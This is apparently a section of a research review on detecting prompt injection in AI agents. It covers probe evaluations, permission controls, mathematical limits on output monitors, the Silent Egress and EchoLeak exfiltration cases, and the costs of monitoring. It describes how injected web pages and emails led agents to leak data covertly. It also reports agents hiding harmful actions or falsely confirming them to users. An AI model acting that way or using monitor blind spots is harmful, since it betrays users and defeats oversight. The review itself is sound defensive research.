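In *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection*, Kale and Vishwanath (2026) examined whether probes with near-perfect published scores really detect injections. They used AgentDojo's four applications and six open models from four families, with about 23,000 runs per model. Immediately before each action, a probe had to classify whether the agent had just read injected text.

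In the usual test of a probe, the harmless moments come from the attacked runs, before or after the injection arrives. Injections in AgentDojo arrive at predictable points in a task and usually make the tool result longer. A probe could therefore score well by learning to recognize the stage of the task and the length of the tool result, without detecting the injection.

To measure this effect, the researchers trained a simple classifier on seven numbers, none of them taken from the model. Four describe position: the step, the number of messages, the number of tool outputs so far, and whether the latest message is a tool output. Three give the lengths of the prompt, the latest tool output and all tool outputs together. The classifier reached an AUROC of 0.96 to 0.98 in applications seen during training and 0.91 to 0.96 in new ones. The probes scored between 0.97 and 1.00 across both settings.

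The researchers then compared each attack with its "clean twin", the same moment in a run of the same task without the injection. The seven-number classifier's AUROC fell to between 0.65 and 0.75. It fell to between 0.59 and 0.65 against "look-alikes", which put a harmless notice in the attack's formatting and so have a similar length. The standard probes had a median AUROC of 0.87 against clean twins in seen applications and 0.90 in new ones, so the probes detected something about the injection itself, but less than their original scores suggested.

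At the default threshold, the probes also raised many false alarms. A clean twin shares the attack's position in the conversation, so it could score above the threshold even when the attack scored higher. Kale and Vishwanath then added attacks stripped of their formatting to the training data, along with clean twins and look-alikes as harmless examples. The table gives medians over the six models, first for seen applications and then for new ones. The last column is for a classifier trained on the same improved data that only counts words and word pairs in the latest tool output.

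| Measure | Standard probe | Probe with improved data | Word counts with improved data |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC, attack against clean twin | 0.87 / 0.90 | 0.98 / 0.92 | 0.99 / 0.99 |
| Clean twins flagged | 80% / 70% | 17% / 6% | 8% / 0% |
| Look-alikes flagged | 98% / 94% | 11% / 10% | 4% / 0% |
| Harmless instructions to people flagged | 90% / 82% | 33% / 15% | 11% / 0% |
| Attacks without formatting flagged | 98% / 95% | 96% / 58% | 85% / 0% |
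| Successful attacks flagged, threshold from the training applications | 79% / 80% | 95% / 82% | 100% / 38% |
| Successful attacks flagged, threshold from the application's own traffic | 86% / 87% | 94% / 74% | 96% / 87% |

The last two rows use stricter thresholds, set to flag 1% of normal tool outputs. At these thresholds, the standard probe's weakness matters much less, because most clean twins score too low to cause an alarm. With a threshold set from the new application's own traffic, the standard probe caught more successful attacks than the retrained one. The retrained probe also used a slightly different classifier, which caught 91% of successful attacks in seen applications even with the old data, so most of the gain there came from the classifier.

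The word-count results weaken the case for internal access. Simple text features ranked these attacks at least as well as hidden states did, although at the default threshold they did badly on unformatted attacks in new applications. The probe's main advantages were that it caught more of those attacks and that its threshold transferred better. The study didn't compare the probe with trained text detectors such as Prompt Guard.

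A published AUROC of 0.97 on the usual test doesn't show that a probe detects injections, because a classifier with no access to the model can do about as well. A convincing evaluation would report that simple classifier's score, a comparison with clean twins, and the share of successful attacks caught at a fixed false-positive rate. The fingerprint study usefully paired each injected text with a clean copy, but it lacks look-alikes.

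The new figures come from only one benchmark, AgentDojo, and one system prompt. AgentDojo reuses the same attacker account within an application, which may have made detection easier in applications the probe had already seen. Kale and Vishwanath didn't test attackers who knew about the probe. Their labels record whether the agent read an injection, not whether it obeyed. In new applications, agents using four of the six models had obeyed far fewer of the attacks that the improved probe missed than of those it caught.

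### Permissions first, monitoring second

If detectors miss attacks, a company may do better to make the harmful action impossible. AWS's *Four security principles for agentic AI systems* argues that security should start with fixed controls outside the model, which determine the tools an agent can use, the operations it can perform and the data it can reach. Rittenhouse and Johnson write that "the model is never the control". Even if injected text overrides an instruction in the system prompt, it can't change a rule in separate software.

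They also advise against combining access to sensitive data, a way to communicate externally and exposure to untrusted content in one agent. The helpdesk agent has all three. Without the web-request tool, it could not send the record even if it fully obeyed the refund ticket. If it also sent replies to customers itself, it could still communicate externally without that tool. The company could then let it write only to the ticket's sender and read only that sender's record.

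The objection is that useful agents need broad permissions. Assaraf found that requiring approval for every action on live systems made agents "nearly useless" during incidents, because they couldn't run routine checks. Many companies avoid the problem by giving agents broad access. SANS Institute's *AI Beyond Prompts* (2026) warns that agents often hold the same standing privileges as the people they assist.

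An agent can have broad permissions overall but narrow ones for each task. On AWS, an agent's basic role applies to everything it does, but the agent can obtain temporary credentials with tighter limits. The helpdesk could issue credentials for one customer's record when a worker opens a ticket and cancel them when the worker closes it. Assaraf's company sets stricter controls on actions that could do more damage. Approved read-only queries run automatically, reversible changes get tighter checks, and irreversible actions need a person.

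This works well for a helpdesk, where the company can list most legitimate actions in advance. It works less well for a coding agent, which may need to run commands nobody anticipated. A list loose enough for its work will also allow some harmful commands, so the company has to rely more on monitoring. For such cases, where a fixed rule can't interpret a single action, Snowflake recommends reviewing the sequence of actions. It still uses isolation and narrow permissions where it can.

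AWS, Coralogix and Snowflake all sell products in this area, and none of their accounts includes measurements of how many attacks strict permissions prevent or how much useful work they block. The argument for putting permissions first rests mostly on logic, because a correctly written rule refuses an unlisted address every time, while a detector will sometimes miss one. But companies make mistakes in writing rules. Assaraf cites a test in which a configuration error gave a Gemini agent internet access and it entered three real systems. A monitor on outgoing connections could reveal such an error even if nobody had noticed the missing rule.

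Monitoring records can also justify giving an agent more freedom. AWS suggests recording what the agent recommended, what a person decided and what happened, then reviewing operations with a good record afterwards instead of approving them in advance. The helpdesk could begin by having a person approve each £50 refund and later check only a sample, while still refusing to send customer records to unlisted addresses.

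## Does a successful injection show in the output?

A company that buys a finished assistant may be unable to put a check between the model and its tools, and may have little to monitor except the answers. Whether the answers are enough to reveal a successful injection depends largely on what the attacker wants.

### Sorting injections by goal

*EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) cites Perez and Ribeiro's 2022 distinction between goal hijacking, which makes a model do the attacker's task, and prompt leaking, which makes it reveal hidden instructions or data. *Trust No AI* (2024) instead classifies attacks by whether they breach confidentiality, integrity or availability, the properties that computer security traditionally protects. Neither scheme separates attacks that show in the answer from attacks that don't. For example, a helpdesk agent breaches confidentiality whether it prints a customer's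 address in a reply or sends the address to an outside server, but the reply contains the address only in the first case.

For monitoring, it is more useful to ask where the attacker's result ends up:

| Goal | Helpdesk example | What the final answer reveals |
|---|---|---|
| Altered answer | The reply directs customers to a fake refund page | The harm itself |
| Leaked text in the answer | The reply contains another customer's address | The leaked text itself |
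| Unwanted action | The agent refunds an order that arrived on time | Perhaps a mention of the refund, perhaps nothing |
| Data sent elsewhere | The agent sends a customer's record to an outside server | Often nothing |
| Stored instruction | The agent saves a false note about refunds | Often nothing that day; later, whatever the note causes |

When an injection changes a system's answer, a reader may be unable to tell. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, describe a scenario in which a user asks an assistant to check for urgent emails. The attack makes the assistant mark an email about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary. Only someone who also looks at the inbox would notice the omission. In another scenario, the agent posts a one-star review and tells the user it has posted the five-star review they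 asked for. A monitor could find the contradiction by comparing the answer with the tool call in the trace, but the answer alone looks like an ordinary confirmation.

Leaked text benefits the attacker only if the attacker receives it. If the helpdesk agent includes a customer's record in a note to a support worker who is already allowed to see that record, the leak does little harm. But if the company automatically emails the agent's replies to whoever opened the ticket, an attacker who opened the ticket receives the record.

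When an injection plants instructions in a model's stored memory, the effect can come later. Dziemian and colleagues cite a 2024 demonstration in which the security researcher Johann Rehberger planted spyware instructions in ChatGPT's long-term memory. The answer may look normal on the day of such an attack, though fixed test questions might reveal the stored text later.

### Where output monitoring is well placed

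A system without tools, such as one that only translates documents or summarises reviews, can only return text, so an attacker has to change that text or make it include something it shouldn't. Every successful attack therefore affects the output being monitored, and the operator can withhold that output before anyone acts on it. This assumes that the software displaying the output only displays it, which was not true of Microsoft 365 Copilot in the EchoLeak case below.

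*BASIS* (2026) reports results for an output check on text tasks such as summarisation and sentiment classification. The check gives the model the suspect text along with an instruction that has a known answer. If the model doesn't return that answer, something in the text has probably overridden the instruction. The check's AUROC was 0.98 on Gemma2-2B and 0.978 on Mistral-Nemo, but 0.611 on Llama3.1-8B and exactly 0.5, or chance, on Qwen3-8B.

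The paper attributes the difference to how readily each model follows injected instructions. A model that ignores the injection still returns the known answer, so its output is the same with and without an attack. *BASIS* counts this against the check, because the paper set out to detect injected text whether or not the model followed it. An operator who only wants alerts about successful injections might count it in the check's favour. The high scores came from the models that attackers could hijack, which are the ones that most need a monitor. However, a model might ignore an injection during the check and follow it during the real task, or the reverse.

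Even when a model has no tools, a small change across many answers is hard to detect from any single answer, as the book reviews in Dima and colleagues' experiment showed.

### A limit on every output detector

For attacks whose result lies elsewhere, there is a mathematical limit on what a monitor can learn from the answer. Let $N$ be the distribution of the system's normal answers, and $A$ the distribution of its answers when an injection has succeeded. A detector with a fixed threshold flags some set $S$ of possible answers. Its true-positive rate (TPR) is $A(S)$, the probability that an attacked answer falls in the set, and its false-positive rate (FPR) is $N(S)$. The total variation distance, which Pant and colleagues apply to a model's internal representations, is the largest gap that any set can produce:

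$$\mathrm{TV}(A,N) = \max_{S}\,\big[A(S) - N(S)\big], \qquad\text{so}\qquad \mathrm{TPR} - \mathrm{FPR} \le \mathrm{TV}(A,N).$$

A better detector can choose a better set, but no set exceeds the maximum. *On the Privacy Properties of GAN-generated Samples* (2022) uses the same inequality to study privacy attacks and credits it to earlier work on hypothesis testing.

Suppose that 95% of attacked answers follow the normal distribution exactly, and the other 5% are so strange that a detector can recognise all of them without a single mistake. A detector with a false-positive rate of 1% will flag 1% of the first group, since those answers are no different from normal ones, and at best all of the second:

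$$\mathrm{TPR} \le 0.95 \times 0.01 + 0.05 \times 1 = 0.0595.$$

The detector therefore catches at most 6% of attacks. For the helpdesk with 100 attacks among 100,000 tickets, it would find about six attacks at best and raise 999 false alarms. The best possible AUROC is 0.525, barely above chance. More training data or a larger model wouldn't help, because the answer doesn't contain the information needed to detect these attacks.

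The limit also shows how different the answers must be for good detection. *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?* (2023) calculates that a true-positive rate of 90% at a false-positive rate of 1% requires a distance of at least 0.89. The paper is about telling machine-written text from human writing, but its theorem applies to any two distributions:

$$\mathrm{AUROC} \le \tfrac{1}{2} + \mathrm{TV} - \tfrac{1}{2}\mathrm{TV}^2.$$

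At a distance of 0.2, no detector can have an AUROC above 0.68.

An operator can get around the limit only by giving the detector more information. If the detector also receives the user's request, the relevant distributions are those of request-answer pairs, which can be further apart. For example, a reply about parcel tracking is ordinary on its own but odd as an answer to a question about a refund. Adding tool calls could increase the distance much further, since the refund attack makes an unusual call before giving an ordinary reply.

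Combining many answers can also help. *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* (2023) shows that a small distance between single texts grows with the number of independent samples. If the distance for one answer is $\delta$, then for $n$ answers it is at least $1 - 2e^{-n\delta^2/2}$. With $\delta = 0.05$, 3,000 answers guarantee a distance of about 0.95. In the idealised case, 59 attacked answers are enough for a 95% chance of including at least one of the strange ones. Combining answers helps against a poisoned tool description but not against a single malicious ticket. It also doesn't help if attacked answers have exactly the same distribution as normal ones.

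### Harmless answers can still be unusual

The idealised case assumes that 95% of attacked answers are statistically normal, which is a much stronger assumption than that they look harmless to a reader. In an invented example, 40% of normal refund replies end with an offer of further help, but 70% of the replies written after a theft do. A reader would not find such an offer suspicious, yet the two distributions are at least 0.30 apart.

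The limit would then allow a detector to catch up to 31% of attacks at a false-positive rate of 1%, but a detector that used only this feature would catch 1.75%, because to flag only 1% of normal replies, it could flag just one in 40 of the replies that contain the offer. A large distance makes good detection possible but doesn't guarantee it at the low false-positive rates that operators need.

The distance has to be measured. A researcher can collect answers from successful attacks and from matching harmless runs, train a classifier on some of them and test it on the rest. Apart from sampling error, the classifier's true-positive rate minus its false-positive rate is a lower bound on the distance. For example, Yin's detector caught 60% of covert executions and flagged 30% of harmless answers, so the distance in that experiment was at least 0.30 if those figures are accurate.

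An upper bound on the distance between two text distributions is much harder to get. *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?* describes estimating the true distance from a finite sample as extremely challenging, because there are so many possible texts. One detector's failure doesn't establish an upper bound, since a better detector might still succeed.

### Silent Egress

In *Silent Egress* (February 2026), Lan, Kaul and two other eBay researchers measured how often an agent leaks data and still gives a harmless answer. The agent was built on Qwen2.5, an open model with 7 billion parameters. The user always asked for a summary of a web page. The software fetched the page and placed its text in the model's context, next to an invented secret. An instruction on the page told the agent to send the secret to a server the researchers controlled, which recorded whatever arrived.

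The researchers ran 16 configurations 30 times each, for a total of 480 runs. The configurations differed in details such as where the instruction appeared (the page's title, description, body or link text) and whether the agent reached the page directly or through a redirect. In 423 runs (88.1%), the agent sent at least one request to the researchers' server. Position made little difference in the simplest version of the attack, which succeeded in at least 29 of 30 runs for each of the four positions.

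According to Lan and colleagues, the final answer was harmless in 95% of the successful attacks, or about 402 of 423. Sampling error is about two percentage points either way, but there is more uncertainty about what counted as harmless. Lan and colleagues say that output-based safety checks would miss these attacks, but they don't define such a check or explain who or what judged the answers. A check for leaked secrets, a filter for toxic language and a comparison with normal summaries could each give a different percentage.

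This study's 95% therefore can't replace the 95% in the idealised case. The summaries written after a leak may have been shorter or vaguer than usual, or have differed in some way no reader would notice. Lan and colleagues didn't test this, although they could have compared those summaries with the ones from their 120 runs on harmless pages.

In those 120 control runs, the agent never contacted the researchers' server, which is good evidence that the injected instructions caused the requests in the other runs. The result does little to show that a network monitor would raise no false alarms, because the researchers counted only requests to their own server, which an agent reading a harmless page had no reason to contact. A monitor in real use isn't given the attacker's address, so it has to assess every unfamiliar one.

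The study also compared defences, using 30 runs for each. Two of them changed the text that the model read, and the others checked its web requests:

| Defence | Runs in which the agent tried to send data | Runs in which it succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% |
| Warning in the system prompt | 66.7% | 66.7% |
| Tags marking web content as untrusted | 100% | 100% |
| Warning and tags | 56.7% | 56.7% |
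| List of allowed domains | 100% | 0% |
| Block on suspicious addresses | 83.3% | 0% |
| Keyword filter on web requests | 23.3% | 0% |
| Filter for random-looking strings | 0% | 0% |
| All of the above | 0% | 0% |

Data still got out in 17 of 30 runs with both the warning and the tags, compared with none of 30 when the software allowed only listed domains. Chance can't plausibly explain that difference, though it could explain the one between the warning alone (20 runs) and the warning with tags (17). The allowlist result was almost guaranteed, since the researchers deliberately chose an attacker's domain that wasn't on the list. They acknowledge that an attacker might send data through a permitted site instead.

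The rows for the two content filters are puzzling because a filter on web requests acts after the model has written one, so it shouldn't affect the attempt rate. Yet that rate fell from 100% to 23.3% with one filter and to zero with the other. Lan and colleagues suggest that the model avoids random-looking strings while such monitoring is active, but they describe no way for the model to detect the filter. With no attempts, that filter had nothing to block, so the zero in its last column isn't evidence that it works.

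Another figure contradicts the paper's own definitions. Leak@k is the share of runs in which sensitive information appears in at least one of the first $k$ requests, so Leak@3 can't be lower than Leak@1. But for half of the configurations, the paper reports a Leak@1 of 0.263 and a Leak@3 of 0.158. The count of 423 doesn't depend on this measure, but the error is a reason to replicate the study before relying on its more detailed results.

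The researchers say their setup also favoured the attacker. They put the secret directly into the context, so the agent didn't have to search for it, and used a minimal system prompt. They tested only one small model, and argue that larger models could be more vulnerable because they follow instructions and use tools more reliably. The results from Dziemian and colleagues don't support this as a general rule. Among 13 models, those with higher scores on a difficult science test tended to be slightly less vulnerable, although the correlation of −0.31 could easily be due to chance.

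### Visible and covert success in larger models

*Will the User Ever Know?* (2026) divides successful attacks into those visible in the agent's final response and covert ones that leave no trace there. Dziemian and colleagues give rough figures for this division on much larger models than the one in *Silent Egress*.

The data come from a competition run by the security company Gray Swan with several AI developers and government institutes. The 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts across 41 scenarios, in which agents used tools, wrote code or operated a computer. To succeed, an attack usually had to pass two checks. A program checked whether the agent had carried out the harmful action, and a language model scored the agent's response from 0 to 10 on up to three criteria, one of which was always concealment. In all, 8,648 attacks succeeded.

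Gemini 2.5 Pro carried out the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, and its response also satisfied the second judge in about 53%. The 53% must be a share of that 16%, since 53% of 16% is 8.5%, the model's overall success rate. Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5 carried out the action in only 1% to 3% of attempts. When the more robust models did carry it out, their responses satisfied the second judge in 24% to 46% of cases, with Opus 4.5 lowest at 24%.

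The true share of covert successes could be higher than the pass rates, because a response could fail the second judge without showing the user any sign of the harmful action. Some scenarios required the response to mislead the user in a particular way, so a response that simply didn't mention the action could fail. Passing also required a score above 7 on every criterion, and the judge read the tool calls as well as the response text. Roughly half to three quarters of harmful actions failed this judge, but the share that left a sign in the answer could be lower, and closer to the 5% in *Silent Egress*.

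Other features of the competition, by contrast, tend to make concealment more common in its figures than in real attacks. Participants had to conceal their attacks to win prizes, while some real attackers won't care what the user learns once the data has been taken. Participants also saw the agent's response before deciding whether to submit an attempt for judging, and presumably submitted few in which the response revealed the attack. The figures are therefore too rough to use in calculating the limit on detectors, but they make it unlikely that covert attacks succeed only against small models.

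### EchoLeak in Microsoft 365 Copilot

Microsoft 365 Copilot answers employees' questions by searching their emails, files and chats. In January 2025, researchers at Aim Labs reported to Microsoft that an outsider could steal this data by sending an employee one email. *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration* (Ravia, 2025) gives the researchers' own account. Their company sells protection against such attacks, but Microsoft confirmed the flaw (CVE-2025-32711) and fixed it on its own servers in May.

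The employee didn't have to open the email or click on anything. When they later asked Copilot a question, Copilot could retrieve the email along with internal documents. In the demonstration, Copilot's answer contained a web address with private data in it. The employee's browser automatically requested the address to display an image, and a Microsoft service passed the request on to the researchers' server.

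*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that Microsoft rated the flaw's severity at 9.3 out of 10 and the US National Vulnerability Database at 7.5. Microsoft knew of no attacks on customers, so there is no real incident whose logs could show what monitors caught. The design of the system does show what each observation point could have recorded:

| Observation point | What it could have recorded |
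|---|---|
| Incoming text | The outsider's email and the internal documents retrieved with it |
| Configuration | No change, but a system that mixed outside email with internal files and let answers load images through Microsoft services |
| Internal states | Perhaps a shift when the email entered the context; only Microsoft could have looked |
| Tool calls | Searches of the employee's own emails and files; no call that sent data out |
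| Network traffic | A connection from the employee's browser to a Microsoft address, then one from Microsoft to an unfamiliar server |
| Final answer | On screen, at most a broken link or image; in the raw text, an address containing private data |

A check on the agent's tool calls could have stopped the refund theft, but it would have found no forbidden call here, because Copilot only searched and wrote, and the employee's browser sent the data. The company's network logs would have helped little more, since connections to Microsoft are normal for anyone using Copilot. Microsoft was in a position to record the second connection, which went from its own service to the researchers' server.

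A monitor on incoming text could have caught the email, but Microsoft's classifier scanned it and didn't flag it. Ravia says the instructions could easily have passed as meant for the employee, which makes this kind of email difficult to recognise as an injection.

The raw answer was a much better place to look for evidence. Before the browser displayed anything, software could have listed every web address in the answer, including addresses nested inside other addresses, and refused any that wasn't approved. Copilot did have a filter that removed outside links, but it didn't recognise the form of link that the researchers used.

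So EchoLeak was hidden from the employee but not from a program that read the raw text. The distance between attacked and normal answers could have been small on the screen but large in the raw text. An operator monitoring answers should therefore check the text the model wrote, not the version the user sees. The check has to run before the answer is displayed, because afterwards the data has already leaked.

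An investigator would have needed the raw text as well. Microsoft's current documentation says that Copilot's audit records identify the files and emails that Copilot accessed, and mark any in which the classifier detected an injection. Such a record could connect an outsider's email with an answer based on internal files, although the mark would be missing if the classifier had missed the attack. The answer itself is stored elsewhere. TechInformed's *Microsoft playbook makes AI incident response a telemetry problem* quotes Microsoft as saying that audit logs don't contain the full text of prompts and responses, and that investigators must get it through separate tools. (This describes current records, and they may have been different in early 2025.)

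*Trust No AI* describes an earlier flaw with the same pattern in Microsoft 365 Copilot, which Microsoft fixed in July 2024. Copilot's answer contained a link with private data that the user couldn't see, and the attacker got the data only if the user clicked. Willison wrote that he had seen attacks of this general kind in a dozen products. Amazon stopped one in its business assistant, Amazon Q, by no longer displaying links. Where users can do without links, hiding them is more reliable than trying to detect malicious ones.

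In ShadowLeak, a 2025 demonstration against ChatGPT's Deep Research feature, the data left by a different route. *Compositional Threat Analysis* explains that the agent itself, running on the provider's servers, visited a web address that contained data from the user's inbox. The request could therefore be missing from both the user's browser and the company's own logs. Only the provider was sure to have a record of it, and a company without that record can't make up for it by reading the agent's answers more closely.

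### An experiment on current models

The existing studies don't compare attacked answers with normal ones on large models. *Silent Egress* has control runs, but it covers only one small model and states no test for a harmless answer. The competition covered a great many attacks on large models, but without that comparison, and developers were asked to switch off their filters. Newer models have since replaced most of those tested, and the results may not carry over. When the researchers tried saved attacks on one newer model, Gemini 3 Pro, 16% succeeded, compared with 45% on Gemini 2.5 Pro.

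A better experiment would give each current model realistic tasks with tools and run every task in three versions: one with an injection, one without, and one with harmless text of similar length and formatting in the same place. The last version matters because a detector can otherwise score well by learning that something was added, as Kale and Vishwanath's work on probes shows. A program would decide from the tool calls alone whether an attack had succeeded. Researchers would then train detectors on the answers from successful attacks and from the harmless runs, and test them on tasks and attacks that weren't in the training data.

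The main result would be the true-positive rate at a false-positive rate of 1%, reported separately for each of the five goals and compared between attackers who try to conceal the attack and those who don't. Each detector should get the raw answer alone, then the answer with the user's request, and finally the whole trace, to show how much each addition helps. People who don't know which runs were attacked should read the displayed answers and judge which ones were, to measure how many attacks are covert in the ordinary sense that a reader doesn't notice them.

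The samples would have to be large. With 10,000 harmless answers, a false-positive rate of 1% has a margin of error of about 0.2 percentage points. With 1,000 successful attacks, a true-positive rate of 6% has a margin of about 1.5 points. Getting 1,000 successes against a model as resistant as Opus 4.5, which carried out the harmful action in about 2% of attempts, would take about 50,000 attempts, compared with the 12,000 made on it in the competition.

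If the best answer-only detector caught half of the data thefts at a 1% false-positive rate, a company that can see only the model's answers would have a usable monitor. If several detectors of increasing strength each caught only about 1% of the thefts, they would be doing no better than random flagging, and the company would need another source of evidence. An untried detector might still find a statistical difference between attacked and normal answers, but the company would have good reason not to depend on that.

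Gray Swan has already published the competition's test environment and given the full set of attacks to the UK AI Security Institute and its American counterpart, CAISI. Those institutes could rerun the attacks on current models and add the harmless runs that the competition lacked.

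## False alarms, delay and private text: what continuous inspection costs

Because some successful attacks leave no sign in the answer, a company may also inspect every ticket and tool call. Almost all of that traffic is harmless, so most of the drawbacks come from inspecting requests that no attacker touched. Some customers wait longer or get no reply, staff investigate false alarms, and the company stores a large amount of private text.

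### Ten attacks among 100,000 requests

Suppose the helpdesk now handles 100,000 requests a day, and 10 of them contain an attack. A detector with a true-positive rate of 90% and a false-positive rate of 1% flags 9 of the attacks and about 1,000 harmless requests, so about one alarm in 112 is real. At a false-positive rate of 30%, which Yin's output detector reached, there are about 30,000 false alarms, and one alarm in 3,300 is real.

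In general, if $\pi$ is the base rate, the share of alarms that are real is

$$\frac{\pi\,\mathrm{TPR}}{\pi\,\mathrm{TPR} + (1-\pi)\,\mathrm{FPR}}.$$

If a reviewer needs two minutes for each alarm, the 1% detector creates about 34 hours of work a day, enough for four people. The 30% detector creates about 1,000 hours, enough for 125.

For half the alarms to be real, the false-positive rate would have to fall to about 0.009%. To be 95% confident that the true rate is that low, a tester would need to run about 33,000 harmless cases without a false alarm. Published test sets are often much smaller. *Context-Aware Prompt Injection Detection via Small Language Models in RAG Pipelines* (2026), for example, reports a false-positive rate of 2.6% from a test set of 659 records.

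Reviewers may have fewer decisions to make than there are alarms, because the same text can cause many alarms. If 400 false alarms come from one customer's standard email footer, a reviewer can read the footer once and exempt that exact wording.

### How common injections are on the public web

The two largest recent counts cover web pages, so they don't show how many requests to a live system carry an attack. In April 2026, Google published a study based on Common Crawl, a public archive with monthly snapshots of two to three billion pages. The researchers first searched for phrases typical of prompt injection, and most matches were harmless, such as research papers and blog posts on the subject. Google's Gemini model then classified each suspicious passage by its intent and by whether it fitted the rest of the page, and people checked the results.

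Many of the remaining injections were pranks, attempts to promote a business or instructions telling AI agents to stay away. A small number were crude attempts to steal data. Google found 32% more malicious injections in the February 2026 snapshot than in the November 2025 one. It gave no counts, so it's unclear how many pages this increase represents.

In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues (2026) searched 1.2 billion pages from October 2025 for 3,963 phrases. They validated the matches, partly in groups of similar cases, and confirmed injections on 9,676 pages, or about 8 per million. Only 43% of the 27,860 matches were real injections, even though the researchers had chosen the phrases to find them.

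Site owners placed about 80% of the injections on their own sites. User comments, which like tickets are written by outsiders, accounted for only 220 injections on 127 pages. The researchers also tested 100 of the injections on 13 models by asking them to summarise the surrounding page. The models followed the injected text in 81 of 5,200 runs (1.6%).

Khodayari and colleagues call their count a lower bound, because their search could find only known kinds of wording. Common Crawl also misses most pages behind a login, where customer-support agents often work. An attacker targeting a particular helpdesk would send it a ticket, which no web archive contains. The true rate for the helpdesk could therefore be much higher or lower than 8 per million. The table shows how much the rate matters for a detector with a true-positive rate of 90% and a false-positive rate of 1%.

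| Attacks among 100,000 requests | Basis | Real alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | Rate on web pages | 0.7 | 1,000 | 1 in 1,400 |
| 10 | Assumption used above | 9 | 1,000 | 1 in 112 |
| 1,000 | Invented large campaign | 900 | 990 | About 1 in 2 |

The same detector would be quite useful during a large attack campaign. On ordinary days, though, almost all its alerts would be false alarms, and reviewers might stop reading them carefully before a campaign began.

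### Blocking, delayed review and sampling

Inline monitoring makes the system wait for a check before it continues. Only an inline check can stop the refund theft, because the record is gone once the application executes the web request. But a false alarm also stops legitimate work. At a false-positive rate of 1%, about 1,000 customers a day would wait for a person to release their request.

Delayed review checks logs minutes or days after the events. The company can then limit further damage by cancelling a leaked key, deleting a false note from the agent's memory, reversing a refund or warning the affected customer, though it can't bring back a stolen record. The delay matters most for attacks that persist. If a malicious tool description affects every request, an hourly review would find it after at most about 4,200 requests, and a nightly review after at most 100,000. A false alarm in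 delayed review takes up only the reviewer's time.

Reviewing only a sample of requests reduces the work further. If the company runs its 90% detector on a random 1% of requests, it has a 0.9% chance of catching any particular attack. With ten separate attacks a day, it has about a 9% chance of catching at least one on a given day and a 93% chance over 30 days. By then, about 297 of the 300 attacks would have gone unnoticed. Sampling works much better against the malicious tool description, which would affect all 1,000 requests in the first day's sample.

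Sampling unflagged requests is a slow way to estimate how many attacks a detector misses. In the example, the detector misses one attack a day among about 99,000 unflagged requests, so someone who reads 1,000 of them has a 1% chance of seeing it. Planting test attacks in copies of real tickets would give a useful estimate much sooner, although only for attacks like the planted ones.

The company could check some actions inline and review the rest later. Suppose 2,000 requests a day lead the agent to contact an unlisted web address. Checking only those calls inline, with a false-positive rate of 1%, would delay about 20 legitimate ones a day. This would stop the refund theft, but not an injection that makes the agent give a customer false information.

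### A cheap filter before a costly judge

A more accurate detector usually costs more to run. The company can save money by running a cheap filter on every request and sending only the suspicious ones to a costly judge, such as a large language model. Let $c_f$ and $c_j$ be the costs of one check by the filter and the judge, and let $q$ be the share of requests that the filter passes to the judge. The expected cost per request is

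$$C = c_f + q\,c_j, \qquad q = \pi\,\mathrm{TPR}_f + (1-\pi)\,\mathrm{FPR}_f.$$

An attack causes an alarm only if both detectors flag it, so the combined true-positive rate is

$$\mathrm{TPR} = \mathrm{TPR}_f \times \mathrm{TPR}_{j\mid f},$$

where $\mathrm{TPR}_{j\mid f}$ is the share of attacks flagged by the filter that the judge flags too. The false-positive rates multiply in the same way.

Suppose the filter costs $0.0001 per request and has a low threshold, so that it flags 98% of attacks and 5% of harmless requests. The judge costs $0.01 and flags 92% of attacks and 2% of harmless requests. If the two make their errors independently, the results for one day are as follows (all the inputs are invented):

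| Design | Attacks caught, out of 10 | False alarms | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filter alone | 9.8 | 5,000 | $10 |
| Judge on every request | 9.2 | 2,000 | $1,000 |
| Filter, then judge | 9.0 | 100 | $60 |

The combination costs 6% as much as using the judge on every request. It catches slightly fewer attacks, but about one in 12 alarms now corresponds to a real attack.

The calculation depends heavily on the assumption that the filter and the judge make errors independently. If a customer forwards a phishing email, both may flag it for the same reason. If the judge flagged 20% of the harmless requests that the filter sent it, there would be about 1,000 false alarms, as many as with the single detector at the start. The company should therefore measure the judge's false-positive rate on text that the filter has already flagged, not on ordinary tickets.

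The judge can only catch attacks that the filter flags. If an attacker finds wording that the filter flags only 40% of the time, the combination catches at most 40% of those attacks, however good the judge is. Lowering the filter's threshold may not help much, because the detectors Biswas tested gave the attacks they missed a probability of 0.01 or less. Google's study had the same weakness. Gemini was only given pages that contained a familiar phrase, and Google acknowledges that the search might have missed unusual phrases.

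### The delay over a whole run

Small classifiers are fast enough to check almost everything inline. *GuardNet* (2026) describes one that takes about 50 milliseconds on an ordinary processor. Language-model judges took roughly 400 times as long on the same hardware, but they had better F1 scores, and an operator would normally run them on faster hardware. *Prompt Attack Detection with LLM-as-a-Judge and Mixture-of-Models* (2026) measured judges at 1.5 to 5.9 seconds per prompt. GPT-5.1 had the best F1 score, 0.871, and took about 4 seconds. The fastest judge, a small Gemini model, scored 0.844. Both models are now old, so a company should repeat the measurement with the judge it plans to use.

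Inspection delays an agent more because each request needs several checks. The agent makes three tool calls for the refund ticket. If the company checks each call before it runs and each result afterwards, as OpenAI's guardrail does, the ticket needs six checks. A 50-millisecond filter would add 0.3 seconds in total, and a 4-second judge would add 24 seconds.

If the filter sends 5% of harmless texts to that judge, the average added delay is 1.5 seconds. If the checks are independent, about 74% of harmless runs never reach the judge and wait 0.3 seconds, while the other 26% wait at least 4.3 seconds. Costs and false alarms are also higher than in the earlier calculation, which assumed one check per request. With six checks, the combined design would cost about $360 a day and could interrupt up to 600 harmless runs.

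*Gate AI* (2026) evaluates a detector that combines several classifiers with a slower second analysis. The median delay was 53 milliseconds, but the mean was 104 and the slowest 5% of checks took at least 571. The false-positive rate was 1.0% on 12,111 samples from 16 public benchmarks. The product's own developers seem to have run the evaluation, so independent tests would be valuable.

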